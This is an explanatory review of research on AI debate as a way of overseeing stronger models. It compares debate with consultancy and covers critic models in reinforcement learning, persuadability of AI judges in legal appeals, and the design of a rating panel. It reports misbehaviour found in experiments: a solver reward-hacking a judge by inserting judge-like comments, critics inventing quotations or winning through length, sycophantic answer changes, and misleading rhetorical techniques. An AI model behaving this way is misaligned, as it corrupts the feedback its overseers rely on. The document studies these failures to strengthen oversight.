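Hiding the story makes the judge depend on the advocates for evidence. In a debate, the advocate for the true answer can quote the decisive sentence, and the opponent can't forge a sentence to contradict it. In consultancy, an advocate for the wrong answer can choose to quote only the genuine sentences that help its case, and the judge can't tell what is missing. Part of debate's advantage is that it brings evidence to a judge who lacks it. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, that advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too.

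### Why persuasion helped two advocates and hurt one

Khan and colleagues also made their debaters more persuasive, mainly by best-of-n selection. A debater wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model, without access to the story, picked the one it predicted the judge would like best. Neither model was told which answer was true. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

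To explain the first result, Khan and colleagues rated each debater twice on the Elo scale used in chess, once for defending correct answers and once for defending wrong ones. When two copies of the same model debate each other,

Prob(correct side wins) = 1 / [1 + 10^(−gap/400)]

where the gap is the rating for correct answers minus the rating for wrong ones. With no gap, the judge is right half the time. A gap of 100 points makes the judge right 64 percent of the time, and 200 points gives 76 percent. If optimization adds 150 points to both ratings, the judge's accuracy doesn't change. It improves only if optimization helps the truthful side more, which is what happened with these stories.

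With a single advocate, the judge can accept every answer. Since the consultant is right half the time,

judge's accuracy = ½ × [share accepted when right + (1 − share accepted when wrong)]

Suppose half of a consultant's answers are correct, and a judge accepts 80 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is 70 percent. If optimization raises these acceptance rates to 90 and 70 percent, the consultant persuades the judge 80 percent of the time instead of 60, but the judge's accuracy falls to 60 percent. If the consultant always persuaded the judge, accuracy would be 50 percent.

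In a debate, one of the two answers has to lose, so the result depends only on the difference in persuasiveness between the sides, and an equal gain for both doesn't change it.

Consultancy did as much harm as it did partly because the judge was too easily persuaded. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says the AI judge had sided with the lone advocate about 90 percent of the time. The follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), used a judge trained to give well-calibrated probabilities. It also changed the debaters' weights by training them to win against themselves, whereas Khan and colleagues had mostly chosen among drafts. The judge still could not see the story. Michael reports that debate was the only format in which stronger advocates made the judge significantly more accurate.

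*Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how human overseers respond to AI advice, found that double consultancy was the best alternative to debate that it tested. In double consultancy, the judge reads a separate argument for each answer, and neither advocate replies to the other. Some of debate's benefit may therefore come simply from hearing a case for both answers.

### When the judge can see everything

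Unlike a judge who has never seen the story, a panel member has the briefs and the record in front of her. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, using weak models to judge stronger ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes debate's lead over consultancy in that work as smaller than in the hidden-story experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* notes that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

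*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* partly explains the mixed results. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a copy of it acted as a critic that was free to agree with the solution. A weaker model, which could see both the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. It made no measurable difference in the other two.

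Where the critic helped, it mainly helped the judge avoid accepting wrong solutions. The false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing errors. Those judges also checked the solutions themselves far less often once they had a critic to read.

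Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so nearly all the benefit came from one independent criticism. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited also used the most capable models. Still, the drop in checking is a plausible risk for a human panel. A busy retired judge may not look up a citation if the critic has found nothing wrong with it.

### Training with debate as the reward

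A critic that helps a judge spot a writer's current errors might help less once the writer trains on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is training on an AI judge's feedback, and reward hacking means exploiting mistakes in the reward. The study's setup is close to how a developer would train an AI judge with a critic, except that the subject was mathematics.

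A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share in its favor. In the debate version, the solver model also learned to play a critic, whose reward was one minus the solver's. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

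Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. The solver had learned to insert comments that looked like the judge's, and by 60 percent of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's own evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3 percent, so the critic recovered

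(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 percent

of the difference. For an AI judge, the stability would matter more than the two extra points, because a developer who can't measure correctness doesn't know when to stop training. Showing the judge two solutions to compare, the format that developers often prefer for collecting ratings, did not help. The solver exploited the judge even sooner.

The critic's behavior was less encouraging. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, since its reward depended on the solver losing. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of the problems. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every exchange by writing at length, and Kenton and colleagues think a critic will normally learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.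 Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors.

When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate again. Replies had not helped the stronger judge, so rebuttals may be worth including mainly when the judge can't check much alone.

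When the correct answers are known, a developer could reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whichever side that favors. Kenton and colleagues also tried this, and the critic quickly learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but was slow to learn to convince the judge. A truthful critic can still fail if the judge doesn't respond to good arguments or gives inconsistent verdicts.

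Experiments have given different results on whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn alongside the solver gave no improvement over having no critic. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, by the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026), instead tested selection among drafts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 hard problems and 50 criticisms of each solution, and a weaker model judged the combinations. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more persuasive and less accurate. Adding ordinary criticisms removed that effect, and selecting the most damaging criticisms gave no measurable further improvement.

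The two results may be compatible, because reinforcement learning gives a solver thousands of chances to learn what a fixed critic misses, while choosing among 50 drafts gives it few. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, adding a rebuttal helped on programming and visual puzzles but made formal proofs less accurate, so the best format depended on the task.

All of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. Kenton and colleagues caution that an AI judge may have much more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones when no such answer exists, as in many legal disputes.

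### People who start with the wrong belief

Legal experts already have their own views when they read a judicial opinion, unlike people answering questions about a story they have never read. Two experiments chose human judges based on their existing beliefs.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. When the consultant argued against a judge's initial belief, accuracy fell from 62.8 to 58.7 percent overall, and from 65.5 to 52.6 percent among people with mainstream views. Consultancy also made some people more confident in answers that were still wrong.

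*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of its 507 participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a specific pair of statements, one true and one false, and nobody had a hidden text. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

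This is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but after the debate people still did only moderately better than a coin flip. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, the final gap of about nine points between debate and consultancy could be due to chance, so the improvement within the debate group is stronger evidence.

Combining several people's answers improved accuracy, which rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when groups voted after reading the debate and more confident members' votes counted for more. People who discussed the case in small groups did no better afterward. They were right 63.0 percent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

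When researchers gave AI judges no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant. On panels made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, members in the minority who had the correct answer gave it up more often than those who had a wrong answer switched to the correct one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. A developer who uses several reward models in place of a panel should therefore build them from different underlying models.

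### Detective stories with a known culprit

Detective stories let researchers imitate a criminal trial while knowing the right verdict, which nobody can be sure of in a real one. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had two AI debaters accuse different suspects in a short mystery, with one of them accusing the real culprit. The debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any. The 369 participants read only the debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

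In most debates, one side used a rhetorical technique that tends to mislead people: writing at greater length, using technical jargon, relying on a logical fallacy, or giving readers an early impression to hold on to. Across debates, both the true side and the false side used each technique. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experiment was too small to show which technique worked best.

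Style still had an effect when an opponent could reply. But the researchers had told the models to use these stylistic techniques, and had kept only debates in which the technique swayed at least one AI judge. The result shows that people are susceptible to the techniques, but not how often training would produce such arguments.

The 30 percent of participants who correctly noticed which side was using a technique chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Attention to evidence may improve judgment, or careful readers may both notice evidence and judge well. An experiment that told half the judges to list the physical evidence first could distinguish between these explanations.

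Participants were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63 percent of the time) than when it spoke second (41 percent). Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues treat this as an effect of order. But they used only four stories and never changed the order within a story, so the two stories in which the true accusation came first may have been easier.

### Fifteen appeals that divided the judges

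The closest legal evidence concerns AI judges that hear both sides. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much a model's decision in a hard case depends on who argues it. They believe a judge should be open to persuasion, but should not decide for whichever side has the better advocate.

The experiment used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. A dissent shows that competent lawyers disagreed about the answer. Four AI models of unequal skill acted as advocates: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and the older GPT-4o. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, giving 1,200 arguments in total.

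The judges were 20 model configurations, some of which differed only in how much time the same model had to reason. In each of about 24,000 trials, the judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner.

Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so if the arguments made no difference, every advocate would win about half the time. For two advocates who win m₁ and m₂ of their n trials against each other, Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability as

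p = |m₁ − m₂| / (2n)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, p is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. It ranges from 0, when both advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when the same advocate always wins. The stronger advocate's win rate is 0.5 + p.

Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Stronger advocates won between 58 and about 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge, when averaged over all pairs of advocates. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time.

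A low score can mean that a judge sticks to its own analysis, or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one and picks almost at random. Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to find out which. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they recorded the model's answer without any arguments, then asked it again with only an argument for the opposite result.

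| Judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Winner changes when the order is reversed | Answer changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano changed its decision in 58 percent of cases when only the order changed, and it usually accepted a one-sided argument, although it looks like the most independent judge in the first column. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept their own view much more often, but reversing the order still changed the winner in more than one case in six, which no legal rule could justify.

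The format also made a large difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A one-sided argument changed its answer in 11 percent of cases when the model saw the argument fresh, but in 55 percent when it came as a reply to the model's own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, since a user appears to be disagreeing with the model. A debate between two opposing advocates has no single user for the model to please.

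#### Legal content and rhetorical form

A strong advocate may win by raising a better legal point or by putting the same point more attractively. To separate these, Suttle and Lillis had advocates argue against copies of themselves and gave only one side a summary of the arguments that the lawyers had made in the real case. With the summary, GPT-4o won between 56 and 68 percent of these contests and GPT-5.1 won between 51 and 59 percent, depending on which of four models judged. The side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, though only one result was statistically significant on its own.

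Good legal content therefore helps, and it seems to help the weaker advocate more. But it doesn't explain most of the stronger models' success, because the summary hardly reduced the gap between strong and weak advocates in the main experiment. Judges were usually easier to persuade in US cases than in Irish ones. The models probably know more US law, so this fits the idea that judges respond partly to legal substance. Suttle and Lillis could not say how much of the effect comes from content and how much from form.

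#### Two law graduates

Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates to read 180 pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side, and the graduates chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, only about ten more than if they had guessed. Like the AI judges, both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest. The AI judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did.

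If a panel's members agreed no better than this, a developer would need many more of them. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.116, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A standard formula for the reliability of an average of k raters gives

k × 0.116 / [1 + (k − 1) × 0.116]

or about 0.57 for ten raters, and it takes about 30 to reach 0.8. Retired judges might agree more, especially about full opinions for opposite results, where the differences are larger. The developer should measure their agreement before paying for thousands of ratings.

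The experiment measures how sensitive the AI judges are to advocacy. It doesn't show that they decided any case wrongly, because the cases had no agreed answer, and a judge who follows the better argument in a close case may be doing what a judge should. Suttle and Lillis did not test experienced human judges, who might be just as sensitive.

### Adding a critic to the panel

A developer could easily copy several features of these experiments. The software that checks quotations from the record should check the critic's text as well as the opinion, since a trained critic may invent quotations too. Members can vote separately before any discussion. The reward model can score each exchange twice, swapping the order of the two sides, and average the results, as Khan and colleagues did with their AI judges.

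The critic also needs a length limit, but the limits from the mathematics experiment may be too tight for law. A critic can say in a hundred words that a later case overruled a precedent, but it needs more to explain why a contract's definitions section changes the meaning of a clause forty pages later. The developer could try several limits on seeded cases (test disputes with a planted detail that settles the result) and keep the one with the lowest false positive rate.

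Some seeded cases should pair a flawed opinion with a critic that misses the flaw. If panel members catch the flaw less often than colleagues who read the same opinion without a critic, the critic has made them less careful. The developer could then ask members to check a few random citations before reading the criticism.

Even with a useful critic, a panel may still accept many wrong opinions. Suppose a model writes 1,000 opinions in seeded cases and 200 are wrong. Without a critic, the panel accepts 40 percent of the wrong ones, or 80 opinions. If a critic lowers that rate by ten percentage points, as in the best AI pairing, the panel still accepts 60. Training would then reward whatever those 60 have in common, so the developer has to measure the false positive rate throughout training.

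In close cases with no agreed answer, the developer can measure how easily the panel is persuaded, even though it can't count the panel's errors. A strong model would defend 100 opinions against a weak critic, and a weak model would defend the same opinions against a strong critic, with different panel members reading each version. If the panel approved 70 opinions in the first version and 45 in the second, its ratings in close cases would depend heavily on the advocates' skill, and the developer would do better to leave such cases out of the training data.
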